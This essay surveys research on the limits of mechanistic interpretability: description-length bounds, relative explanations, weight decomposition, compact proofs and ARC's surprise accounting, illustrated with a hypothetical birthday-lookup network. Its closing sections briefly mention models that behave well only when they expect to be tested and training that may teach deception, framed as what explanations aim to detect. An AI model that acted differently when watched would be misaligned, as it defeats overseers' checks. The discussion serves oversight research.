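*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats a network as a function f that gives one output for each input, and an explanation as a simpler function g with the same kinds of input and output. If the Kolmogorov complexity K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, f and g must give different outputs for at least one input.

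The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. If g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. Because the theorem concerns the whole function, it gives the 15 million bits for the birthday network without requiring a million names in one input.

But an error on one input may not matter much. Leaving one person out of the birthday table saves 15 bits and makes the explanation wrong about one name in a million. Rao also shows that the largest error is at least the smallest distance between two different outputs, but for the birthday network that is only one day. The paper extends the result to average error, but only if every input has some chance of coming up. Otherwise an explanation could be wrong about all the inputs that never come up and still have an average error of zero.

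Rao's proof limits how much an explanation can be shortened by allowing mistakes. It concerns functions that give a random yes or no to each input, so a complete table needs one bit per input. The proof shows that an explanation up to about 18% of the table's length is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The paper states the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table. This can't be right, because an explanation that stored the first 60% of the answers and gave "no" for all the others would be wrong on only about 20% of the inputs.

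A similar counting argument gives more useful figures for the birthday network. A text of a given length can describe one table exactly, but it also describes many other tables with, say, 1% of the dates wrong. If we multiply the number of possible texts by the number of tables that each one covers, the result has to be at least as large as the number of tables we want to describe. For a share δ of wrong dates, this gives a minimum of about

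15 − H(δ) − 15δ

bits per person, where H(δ) = −δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ) is the number of bits per person needed to record which dates are wrong.

| Share of dates that may be wrong | Minimum length for nearly all tables |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0 million bits |
| 1% | 14.8 million bits |
| 10% | 13.0 million bits |
| 50% | 6.5 million bits |

The last figure is less than half of 15 million because the explanation doesn't have to indicate which of its dates are correct. Allowing a few errors therefore shortens an explanation of patternless facts very little. It could help much more with a network whose behaviour is mostly regular, because the explanation could leave out the few odd exceptions.

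Rao also argues that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, even for smooth functions, whose outputs can't change quickly. Rao divides the input space into small cubes and stores one value for each, so the explanation is again a lookup table. A table of this length is always sufficient, but many functions need a much shorter explanation. Rao states a lower bound too, but it can't hold for every smooth function, because a constant function is smooth and can be explained with a single number.

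### What the proofs take for granted

All three papers require an explanation to work in place of the network, without access to it. Suzuki and Wang's theorem enforces this by requiring the same interpreter for every network. If the interpreter could contain the network, an empty page would be a completely faithful explanation. The inequality would still hold, but only because the constant c, which includes the interpreter's length, would be larger than every other term.

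We could also give the interpreter only the facts that the network has stored. Given the table of dates, an explanation of a few kilobytes is enough to produce all of the birthday network's answers, and none of the theorems rules this out. The relevant quantity is then the conditional description length of the behaviour given the facts. The theorems don't address whether anyone can extract those facts from a real network.

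The theorems also concern the length of a text that reproduces the network's outputs, which could be just a lookup table. They don't limit how briefly one can describe the steps between a name and a date. Suzuki and Wang point out that their result also covers a network's internal values if we count them as part of the output. A single question could then require far more than 15 bits, because the internal values depend on the weights. But an explanation would have to let us recover every internal value, which is much more than most people want when they ask how a network finds a date.

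Both papers that discuss regulation draw broad conclusions from these results. Suzuki and Wang think governments should assume that explanations of AI will always be incomplete, and that researchers should explain only the behaviour that matters for a given use. Rao argues that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people understand and negligible error. The results support these conclusions well when the network is full of patternless facts and the explanation has to replace it. But an inspector who is allowed to run the network can look up a birthday there, so the explanation doesn't need to include it.

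## Explaining the machinery and treating stored facts as data

Lucius Bushnaq, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Goodfire, thinks it is too early to worry about how long a complete explanation would be. In a short post, he compared himself to a 17th-century scholar who has no idea how a Toyota Corolla can move. Bushnaq likewise has no idea how GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, can talk. He wants the equivalent of a basic account of combustion engines, rather than a description of every plate and cable in the car.

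In another post, Bushnaq guesses that database entries and memorised sequences of two or three words take up a lot of the bits in GPT-4's weights. Researchers would have to find out how to extract these entries, but once they had looked at a few and understood the general pattern, most of the others would hardly matter for understanding how GPT-4 answers a question about, say, strawberries. They would still need to know how the rest of the model uses its stored knowledge, and how it performs tasks that no programmer yet knows how to code.

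This would be a relative explanation, which describes the machinery and takes the stored knowledge as given. It gives up premise 3 of Lillicrap and Kording's argument, because nobody could use it to answer factual questions without also having the facts. It would also be of limited use for checking every part of a network for dangers. Bushnaq wants a general science of intelligence, and he grants that knowing what every function in a program does may not tell us what the program will do if we run it for a year.

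### Why the facts may be the easy part

*Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023) is the transcript of a September debate between Bushnaq and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had published a long critique of interpretability research. Segerie points out that strong chess players memorise what to do when only a few pieces are left. He argues that a chess network may have done the same, and that there may be no short description of what it memorised. Bushnaq agrees that chess programs and language models contain such material, for example the name of Tom Cruise's mother, but he compares it to the contents of a hard disk. He thinks we can set those contents aside and study how the program selects what to read and when, which he considers the difficult part.

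He also argues that programmers in 2005 knew how to build a database but couldn't write a program that could talk, so GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor, must contain algorithms that nobody knows how to write. This doesn't quite follow, because the programmers may have lacked the contents of the database, the millions of small facts about how people use words. Lillicrap and Kording would say roughly the same.

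Bushnaq expects the rest of the model to have a short description because language models work on text they have never seen. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. A polynomial with that many coefficients, fitted to text from the internet, would do terribly on anything new because it would in effect be a lookup table. Bushnaq explains the difference with singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that counts a network's effective parameters. If we can move the weights along a line without making the fit worse, the solution has one fewer effective parameter, and if we can move them anywhere on a plane, it has two fewer. Training seems to find solutions with far fewer effective parameters than weights.

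This is a good reason to think that GPT-3 contains general rules, but it is little evidence of how many there are. The effective parameters also have to hold the facts, and counting the parameters doesn't separate the facts from the machinery. A commenter on the transcript added that even if the number of parameters fell from a trillion to 100 million, people still couldn't comprehend them all. Segerie objected that people might not be able to understand a description just because it is short. Bushnaq himself called it a "leap of faith" to assume that the short description looks like an algorithm one could run.

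### A program that could talk

Bushnaq proposes that if we understood language models, we could sketch Python code that could talk, without using training to produce any of it. Lillicrap and Kording set almost the same standard for explaining image classifiers and Go-playing networks, and doubted that anyone would meet it. Given what Bushnaq says about databases, his test presumably lets the program read its facts from a file. The programmer would then need to know how to use a large store of facts, but not the facts themselves.

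The test is hard to pass by accident, since people who only think they understand something tend to get stuck when they have to program it. But someone who writes a program that talks has shown only that they understand one way to produce language, and GPT-4 may use a different one. Segerie thought it would be easier to write such a program from scratch, with the help of language models, than to reverse engineer GPT-4. He compared this to a software engineer who finds a bug in code they don't understand and rewrites the whole module instead of patching it. If he is right, someone could pass Bushnaq's test without looking inside a network. But Bushnaq wants more than a program that talks, and in the debate he asked for a description equivalent to the network's low-level behaviour but simpler.

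### The birthday network, given the birthdays

If F is the set of facts a network has stored and N is the network, the length of a relative explanation should be close to K(N | F), the description length of the network given those facts. N could mean either the network's answers or the weights that produce them, so we calculate both for the birthday network. The figures below assume that the program that looks up dates and the program that trains the network each take 4 kilobytes, or 32,000 bits.

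| What we describe | What is already given | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer | The names | about 15 million |
| Every answer | The names and dates | at most 32,000 |
| Every weight | Nothing | at most 1.6 billion |
| Every weight | The names and dates | at most about 32,000 |

Supplying the dates makes the description of the answers much shorter, as defenders of relative explanation would hope, but we learn nothing about the network from this. The description would be just as short for any network that gets every birthday right, however it finds the dates.

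The last row concerns the weights of one particular network, but we can reach it without knowing anything about how the network works. The birthday network's training data are the names and dates. Its initial weights come from a random number generator, which produces the same numbers whenever we start it with the same seed, and a seed takes up only about 64 bits. If we rerun the training program with the same data and seed, and the computer does the arithmetic in the same order, we get all 100 million weights back exactly. The program, data and seed together are a perfectly faithful description, thousands of times shorter than the weights, but they don't tell us how the network gets from a name to a date.

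Training programs for language models are also short. Willison (2025) reports in *nanochat* that the programmer Andrej Karpathy has published all the code needed to train and run a small chatbot. The code is about 8,000 lines long, and the training costs about $100. Karpathy has also written a single Python file that trains and runs a tiny language model using only Python's standard library. A note at the top of the file, reproduced in *Micro-GPT art project by Andrej Karpathy*, describes it as "the complete algorithm."

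That is true of the procedure for training and running the model. The file even contains the forward pass. But the file would be the same if we trained the model on different text, and it doesn't explain what the trained model's calculations achieve. Bushnaq's test excludes programs like this because it forbids training.

A commenter on the debate had heard several people guess that an algorithm for general intelligence would need only about 100,000 bytes, given memory and sensory data. If that is a learning algorithm, the guess explains as little as Karpathy's file does about how the resulting system would think.

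### The steps have to match

A short conditional description explains a network only if it describes what happens between question and answer. Each step in the description must correspond to something the network does during a forward pass, and changing that step must have the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network.

Suppose we claim that the birthday network computes a position from the letters of a name and reads the date stored there. We could test this by interrupting the network while it processes one person's name and replacing the position with another person's. If the claim is right, the network should output the second person's birthday. If the network instead compares the incoming name with every stored name, we won't find a computed position to replace. We could not test the training program this way, because none of the training happens while the network is answering.

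The explanation also has to include how the network finds the right entry. We listed the dates alphabetically by name, but the network may store each date across thousands of weights. If we needed a separate instruction to find each person's date in the weights, the instructions could be as long as the table.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) set a similar standard in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They say a full explanation should be an algorithm that runs from input to output and is essentially equivalent to the network's own. Their method splits the weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input.

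They give an example of a worthless split. For each training example, we invent a piece that, on its own, gives the network's exact output on that example. We then add one more piece so that the pieces add up to the right total, and declare that the network never needs it. For the birthday network, this would give a million pieces, one for each name. Together they would be a lookup table that reproduces every answer, and we could make it without looking inside the network.

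To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay nearly the same no matter which unneeded pieces we remove, fully or partly. The invented pieces fail this test because each was made to work alone, and leaving a few hundred others in place will probably make the answer wrong. If the pieces were real working parts of the network, leaving the unneeded ones in place would do no harm.

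But parts that play almost no role on a given input still produce a little noise, and someone who searches long enough may find a combination in which the noise adds up and changes the output. Requiring complete robustness could therefore exclude explanations that Bushnaq and colleagues would consider good. They don't have a full solution, but suggest testing the combinations that people would realistically want to try when studying or editing the network.

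### Whether there is an engine to find

One reader who replied to Bushnaq's post about the Corolla doubted that the sketch he wants exists, because language models may not have key internal mechanisms. The reader guessed that something close to a sketch exists but would be disappointing, and that there might also be something tremendously complex that would be illuminating to anyone who could fully understand it. A disappointing sketch might be that the model combines a huge number of rules of thumb about which word comes next, which could be true but about as uninformative as "The network looks up birthdays".

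Segerie had some evidence for this view. Noam Chomsky and other linguists have worked for decades on describing the structure of language, and their descriptions remain incomplete. Everyday concepts are also hard to define. Defining a human as a featherless biped, for example, leaves room for counterexamples. If language consists largely of rules with exceptions, a description of the machinery for using it may be very long, even after we set aside facts such as birthdays and founding dates.

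Segerie also cited a well-known study of how GPT-2, an earlier and much smaller model than GPT-3, selects "John" or "Mary" to continue a sentence. The researchers traced much of GPT-2's performance on this task to a group of attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. The description was already huge, and it didn't explain all of the performance or how GPT-2 predicts that a name should come next.

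Bushnaq blamed the way the researchers had divided up the model. He compared them to people who try to understand a laptop by recording its transistors and asking whether one of them is the transistor for the web browser. He thought they should look for the general rule that turns transistor states back into program code, which would be much the same for many programs. He may be right, but at the time he could name only one network that anyone had probably reverse engineered correctly. It did modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A short rule generates all its answers, so that success is little evidence about whether language has a short rule too.

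The reader who doubted the sketch also questioned whether researchers who start from a network's small parts can explain something as broad as how GPT-4 talks without being able to explain arbitrary parts of it very accurately. A mechanic can see where a car's engine is, but nobody knows in advance which parts of GPT-4 matter for talking, and most of them may. The reader thought it more promising to start from the broad questions and work downwards.

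Bushnaq's hope of learning the general pattern from a few examples depends on how uniform the network is. Suppose we trace 300 randomly chosen names through the birthday network and find the same steps each time. If 1% of all names took a different route, we would have only about a 5% chance of missing it. So we could be fairly confident that our account covers at least 99% of the names without tracing most of them. But talking involves many different tasks. If we traced 300 sentences through GPT-4, each might depend on rules that the others didn't use, and we would have learned 300 separate things instead of a general pattern.

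Others in the discussion wanted to change the goal. One would be satisfied with understanding the principles well enough to build a machine that talks in a toy language. Another thought the goal should be to shorten the computation, not the network's description.

### Very small story-writing models

Another suggestion was to start with networks small enough that someone might describe them completely. Eldan and Li (2023) had noted in *TinyStories* that language models with around 125 million weights could rarely write more than a few words of coherent English. They trained far smaller models on simple children's stories that larger language models had written. The stories were meant to teach grammar and reasoning with as little factual knowledge as possible, so the models offer a way to study machinery without having to separate it from a large store of facts.

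The readers disagreed about how much people could learn from them. One expected to find memorised word sequences and simple rules of thumb, which might reveal nothing about GPT-4. Another replied that GPT-4, and perhaps the human mind, might also consist of rules of thumb.

The first reader then spent a morning with the models and came to think that fully explaining one would be a decent research project. The smallest one the reader tried has 21 million weights and a single layer. In one of its stories, a boy called Caleb is eating an onion in the garden when Caleb appears with a magical lake, and the boy offers to help him find his way home. A two-layer model produced a mostly sensible story about a lazy bear. The reader proposed writing out one of the models as Python code with lookup tables, then asking whether a simpler explanation still seemed possible. Another participant recommended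 using a model with three or four layers, because the single-layer model had learned to write grammatical sentences but not coherent stories.

*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more varied collection of stories for this sort of research, because 59% of the originals contained the words "once upon a time". It also compared two single-layer models, one trained on the old stories and one on the new. Each had 8 million weights and a design that makes the weights unusually easy to read. Leaving out attention, the researchers could reduce the rest of each model to a table of about 10 million numbers, which show how strongly each word or word fragment promotes each possible next one.

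Most of the numbers were unremarkable, and the few extreme ones mostly represented memorised pairs. Both models had learned to complete split words, for example by following "decor" with "ations". In the model trained on the old stories, the strongest link ran from the start of a text to "once", and 6 to 10% of the extreme values came from stray characters in the data.

This fits Bushnaq's guess that memorised word sequences take up part of a language model. But the complete table has more entries than the model has weights, so it is a short description only if we keep the extreme values and ignore the rest. The table also leaves out everything that depends on combining several words, which is where we would look for the machinery of storytelling.

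Work on splitting weights into pieces has since moved to larger models. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs Smith (2025) used an earlier version of the method to recover an expected two-step mechanism in a toy network. They also found pieces of GPT-2 small that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball. Bushnaq and colleagues tested their own version on a model trained on the newer stories, then applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million weights trained on a large and varied collection of text. They traced how that model chooses a gendered pronoun and how it closes brackets, and they changed which emoticons it predicts by editing one piece by hand.

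They haven't yet met their own standard for a full explanation. Their diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another on a given text, but nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagrams without running the model. Removing supposedly unneeded pieces can also change the output drastically. When a search program spent 20 steps looking for the most damaging way to remove them, the divergence between the altered and original outputs (zero if identical) reached 0.83. After 320 steps, it was 40.2.

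Even a better split might not be the simplest explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of each forward pass, but the method looks for a short description of the weights the model uses on that pass. They call this a proxy, and say they have no principled general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

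## Shortening the account of the computation instead of the description of the network

Jason Gross, who works on interpretability and software verification, also wants a short account of what a network does when it runs. He calls this "compressing the trace", where the trace is the full record of the operations a network performs on a set of inputs. A typical language model uses every weight at least once for each word it reads, so its trace over the training text is far longer than the list of its weights.

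In Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross illustrates the difference with a network that always correctly finds the largest of several numbers. The description "it computes the maximum" is very short and covers all of the network's answers, but it doesn't explain how the network arrives at them. A short account of the trace would have to explain why these particular multiplications and additions always produce the largest number.

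One of the researchers behind this work made the same point in reply to Bushnaq's post about the Corolla, arguing that we should measure length from the trace of the network on every piece of training data rather than from the list of weights. Someone who knew that a spark can ignite petrol could follow a frame-by-frame record of a moving car and eventually accept that it can move, though they couldn't hold the whole record in their head. We are in the same position with neural networks, because we understand every operation in the trace. In this sense we already have a complete explanation of how GPT-4 talks, but we lack a shorter one.

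Researchers can shorten a network's trace while lengthening its description, by rebuilding the network to have many more weights but use only a small fraction of them on any one input. Some language models already work like this. By Gross's rough figures, DeepSeek-V3 has 600 to 700 billion weights, but its trace is about as long as that of an ordinary model with 40 billion.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

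Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure how much an explanation shortens the trace by turning the explanation into a compact proof. This is a proof of a bound on the network's performance that takes less computation to check than running the network on every input. Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that reads the network's weights and outputs a number, such as 95%. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the network's accuracy is at least the number the program outputs. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is in effect the number of operations the program performs. This length doesn't include the time people spend studying the network to find the proof.

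The longest proof of a network's accuracy runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. The shortest runs nothing and proves only that the accuracy is at least 0%. We can get a bound between these without understanding the network, by running it on some of the inputs. If the network is always right, running it on half of the inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50%. An explanation is useful if it lets us prove a higher bound than we could by using the same number of operations to run individual inputs.

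Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 very small transformers, each trained from a different random start to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so every one can be tested, and the networks were right on an average of 99.92% of them. Each network has one layer with a single attention head, which determines how much each of the four numbers contributes to the output. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it would, so the largest usually gets most of the attention, and the network copies whichever number gets the most to its output.

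| Proof | What it uses about the network | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The answer comes from one of the four numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Larger numbers also get more attention, whichever number comes last | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one of the methods for combining errors | The same | 2 million | 34.9% |

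The cubic proof is much shorter because it checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 50, 12, 31, 20, these include 50, 12, 12, 20 and 50, 31, 31, 20. Gross and colleagues prove that if a network of this design is right on all the simpler inputs formed from a given input, it must be right on that input too. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the number of possible values, 64, instead of its fourth power. With 34 million operations, we could run the network on only about four of the 16.8 million inputs, which would guarantee an accuracy of 0.00002%. With the same number of operations and a very modest insight into the network, the cubic proof guarantees 95.3%.

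The sub-cubic proofs save more operations by considering two of the three numbers at a time and assuming the worst about the third. This loses a lot of accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants, and some guaranteed practically nothing.

Proofs of the same length also gave better bounds for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. This is some evidence that the bound measures how faithful an explanation is, although even the clearest correlation was only moderate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it can grade an explanation from any source on both accuracy and simplicity. The length of a compact proof counts every operation, whereas a count of the explanation's steps could treat running the whole network as a single step.

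The experiment has limits. Gross and colleagues say that their proofs led to no really new insights, and that they could shorten the part about copying only a little. A short rule also generates every answer in the task, so these networks don't need to store facts about the world.

### What the stored facts cost

Gross suggests a general scale for explanations of this kind. The baseline is the number of data points multiplied by the number of weights, which is roughly what it costs to run the network on everything. The target is the number of data points plus the number of weights, because a proof that reaches it looks at everything only once. For the birthday network, with a million names and 100 million weights, the calculation is:

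| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 million × 100 million | 100 trillion |
| Target | 1 million + 100 million | 101 million |

The target is an account of the computation about a million times shorter than the baseline. In the baseline, the network uses all its weights for every name, so the weights that store one woman's date of birth also take part in 999,999 calculations that have nothing to do with her. If we could show where the network stores each date and that no date affects anyone else's answer, a program could read each date once, instead of a million times, and compare it with the list.

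The dates don't get any shorter, so a proof that the network gets every birthday right still has to check all 15 million bits. But by this measure, an explanation as long as the network is a great success, even though that length made Greenblatt's ten-terabyte manual seem hopeless. A person would read only the general argument and leave the 101 million operations to a computer.

The measure also excludes the short training program that reproduces all of the network's weights. If training uses each fact 1,000 times, rerunning the program takes at least 100,000 trillion operations, a thousand times the baseline, and we would still have to test the network afterwards.

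The difficulty is showing that the stored facts don't interfere with one another. At the time of the interview, Gross was working on proofs based on crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on all of a network's layers at once. These proofs treat the network's activity as a sum of features, the items in the crosscoder's dictionary, and check every pair of features for interactions. This step takes roughly as much computation as n² forward passes, where n is the number of features. If each of a million people's dates were a separate feature, there would be about a trillion pairs to check, and the proof would be a million times longer than the baseline. For that many people, the method saves work only if there are fewer than about 1,000 features.

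Gross and Filan tried to estimate whether crosscoder proofs would beat brute force for language models, but did not reach an answer. For a network that stores many facts, there would need to be a general reason why the facts don't interfere with each other, such as different facts using different weights. Gross says that a later study of modular addition, another task with a short rule, roughly reached the target for one part of a network, though with rather poor bounds.

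### Noise and the models people use

Even for the networks that find the largest number, almost all the work of a proof is in accounting for the difference between the real network and an idealised version of it. Analysing the idealised version takes little computation. For example, the attention pattern comes from multiplying four tables of numbers together. The result consists mostly of one simple component, about 620 times as large as the next, and Gross thinks the networks may do slightly better without the other components. But those components aren't exactly zero, so a proof has to show that they do no harm.

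We could do this by multiplying the tables out, but that makes the proof longer. To avoid multiplying them out, Gross and colleagues had to assume that the small errors in each table combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound on accuracy became worthless. Gross compares this to proving that a person will grow. Describing how growth works isn't enough, because we would also have to rule out every poison that could kill the person, including those lethal in tiny doses.

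This is much harder for larger networks because they have non-linear steps between the multiplications, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The errors can then interact in so many ways that checking them may amount to running the network on every input, which isn't realistic. Running a network on every possible list of 20 numbers, instead of four, would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4, according to Gross's estimate.

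Gross told Filan that we shouldn't expect compact proofs about models such as GPT-4 unless developers change the models to make them easier to prove things about. Without such changes, a proof could do little more than run the model and merge a few nearly identical inputs, such as two texts that differ only in a capital letter. He thinks developers might be willing to change a model where the stakes are extremely high, and he knows of no fundamental obstacle to proofs about such models. He also says that existing interpretability research looks "horrible" by the standard of compact proofs, though he thinks it does decently at discovering meaningful structure.

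### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, was more pessimistic about proofs. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that provable guarantees won't work for large networks, because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros, but it is a sensible guess unless someone finds a pattern. ARC wants to explain networks in the same way, by assuming that their parts are unrelated except where someone has pointed out a relationship, and giving a best estimate instead of a guarantee. For the networks that find the largest number, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

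Without proofs, ARC needed another way to measure an explanation. Surprise accounting adds up two quantities, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation is roughly the number of coincidences it relies on. The remaining surprise depends on how likely the behaviour would be by chance, given the explanation.

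ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each either TRUE or FALSE. The circuit's upper and lower halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate swaps TRUE and FALSE. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs, and the task is to explain why.

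1. With no explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE. That is one bit of surprise per input, or 256 bits in total.
2. The final gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time if its inputs are random. Noticing this costs 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND gate. The remaining surprise is 256 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits, so the total is 107.25.
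3. The NOT gates follow a pattern. Each connection in the upper half has a counterpart in the lower half. In the first layer, exactly one connection of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. The two halves therefore tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78.125%. The 15 pairs cost 15 bits, and the remaining surprise falls to 91.17 bits. With the bit for the OR gate, the total is 107.17.
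4. Wherever the upper half has an AND gate, the lower half has an OR gate, and the other way round. The seven pairs cost 7 bits. It now follows that the lower half always outputs the opposite of the upper half, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR gate must output TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

The pattern of NOT gates saves less than a tenth of a bit by itself, but the last step wouldn't work without it. Someone who built an explanation one step at a time, and kept only steps that clearly reduced the total, might never find the best explanation.

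ARC also uses the total to decide when to stop looking for a shorter explanation, by comparing it with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. The circuit's designer drew the upper half at random, made the lower half its exact opposite and joined them with an OR gate. The circuit has no other structure, so there is no reason to expect an explanation much shorter than 23 bits.

### When a lookup table is good enough

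When a network has memorised facts, ARC considers a lookup table a good enough explanation of its answers if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. If the network uses general rules, an explanation that describes them may have a lower total, and then the table isn't good enough.

It is surprising that the birthday network always gives the right date, because a random guess would be right only once in 32,768 tries. Each right answer therefore carries 15 bits of surprise.

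| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 million | 15 million |
| Lookup table | 15 million | 0 | 15 million |
| Lookup table and a 4-kilobyte account of how the network finds a date | 15.03 million | 0 | 15.03 million |

By this standard the lookup table is good enough, but so is giving no explanation. Describing how the network finds a date slightly increases the total surprise, because knowing the procedure doesn't make anyone's birthday less surprising. This is reasonable if we want to know why the network gives one date and not another, since the only answer is that training put the date there. But surprise accounting gives us no reason to look for the mechanism in a network that only recalls patternless facts. The length of the trace does, because knowing where the dates are stored could make a proof a million times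 shorter.

Surprise accounting is more useful when some facts follow from others. Suppose the network also outputs each person's star sign. A lookup table for the twelve signs needs about 3.6 million extra bits. If the network works out the sign from the stored date, a rule of a few hundred bits explains all the signs, so the table is no longer good enough.

ARC has since tried surprise accounting on trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny networks, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these has 10 weights, compares two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 times. ARC's explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing numbers calculated from them, and 22 for two pairs of numbers that are equal to within one part in 2,048. ARC thinks training plausibly also needed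 about 40 bits of selection to find these weights, so it counts the network as fully understood.

ARC more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but substantial work hasn't been enough to understand one with 432 weights. The researchers worked out what several of its 16 neurons do, and they used the same idea to design a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't use what they knew to get a good estimate of the original network's accuracy, which is 95.3%.

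Lillicrap and Kording blame the difficulty of explaining networks on the facts they absorb. At least by ARC's demanding standard, though, setting those facts aside would leave most of the problem unsolved. The networks in *AlgZoo* contain no facts about the world, yet researchers who specialise in explaining networks have been unable to explain one with 432 weights to that standard.

### Whether to explain what the network learned from data

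Language models contain facts about the world, and a researcher who worked at ARC until January 2025 thinks its programme is most likely to fail on them. For example, GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". The former researcher calls this connection an empirical regularity, meaning a pattern in the training data that an explanation of the network should simply accept. The explanation need not cover the 2008 election, the economic conditions at the time or any earlier causes, because none of them is inside GPT-2.

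It is hard to say which patterns we may accept in this way. If we accepted "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as another pattern, our explanation couldn't reveal a model that behaves well only because it expects a test. ARC wants explanations mainly to find such models.

An explanation can also go too far by relying on theories the network never learned. A network may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having a theory that connects the two. We could shorten our explanation by deriving both facts from gravity, but a program that searched for such connections might use far more computation than training did. The former researcher thinks explanations should cover only what the network understands, but doubts that anyone can define this. It is unclear what "understands" would mean for a network that finds the second-largest number.

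A defender of ARC's approach replied that training already solves this problem. The training program only reduces the loss, with no instructions about which facts to memorise and which to derive from something more general, and the network ends up memorising "Obama" and using a common rule for falling fruit. A search for explanations might sort the facts in the same way if it had the right measure of success. The former researcher answered that the search is harder than training, because it must reliably explain deception even when deception doesn't affect the network's performance, without wasting effort on the countless other things that don't affect it either.

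Another participant suggested replacing real data with inputs that a second network generates from random numbers, which would make any question about the first network's behaviour purely mathematical. But someone has to train the second network on real data, so we would face the same question about that network. An ARC researcher eventually agreed that ARC couldn't avoid empirical regularities in any realistic application, but had hoped to explain purely mathematical cases first.

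### ARC's answer in 2025 and 2026

In an earlier article, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC concluded that an explanation probably sometimes needs more numbers than the network it explains. For example, the rules of the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid, take up perhaps 200 bits, but explaining what happens on the grid may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC still hoped that a program could find such patterns with no more computation than the simulation uses.

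ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) makes the goal more concrete by proposing a search for an algorithm that receives a network's weights and an explanation at most roughly as long as the weights. The algorithm should estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time. It must work from the network's structure, without assuming that inputs it hasn't tried resemble those it has. People don't need to understand the explanation, so premise 4 of Lillicrap and Kording's argument no longer applies.

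For example, suppose a circuit has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, but only the first ten affect its output. By chance, it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation should include the fact that only ten inputs matter, but it doesn't need to include the 49%, because the algorithm can find that figure by trying all 1,024 combinations. ARC therefore wants the explanation to contain the structure and leaves accidents for the algorithm to calculate when it needs them.

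Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, has since clarified which empirical regularities may go unexplained. In the same discussion, he said that ARC used to expect some facts about computation to remain unexplained, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This worried ARC, because if we can accept the queen's value without explanation, we might as well accept without explanation that a model tells the truth. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone. If a chess network is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, that follows from how the two play, so an explanation should imply it. Only patterns in outside data, such as "Obama" after "Barack", may remain unexplained.

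ARC prefers the simplest of these patterns. Christiano thinks that "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it would be a poor pattern to accept without explanation. The pattern that "Obama" follows "Barack" is much simpler and takes up only a tiny part of the weights. If the data come from a random function, he says, no explanation is shorter than the list of inputs and outputs. The same is true of the table of birthdays.

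*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of ARC's researchers, explains why ARC treats data and models differently. We can't deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice, so we have to count. ARC is willing to learn about the world from samples because nobody has optimised the world to mislead us. But training has optimised the model to look good to us and may have taught it to deceive us, so a sample of its good behaviour isn't enough.

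On this view, an explanation of the birthday network may take the dates as given but must show why the network outputs them. Bushnaq also wants a relative explanation like this, but ARC wants it to cover everything the network does and doesn't expect people to understand it. This is a sensible way to decide what we must explain, but it leaves some cases unclear. If the network had memorised all the star signs separately, the simplest account of the data would still derive them from the dates, even though the network doesn't. ARC wants to describe the data as simply as possible and also to include roughly the facts the model has learned, and these aims seem to conflict here.

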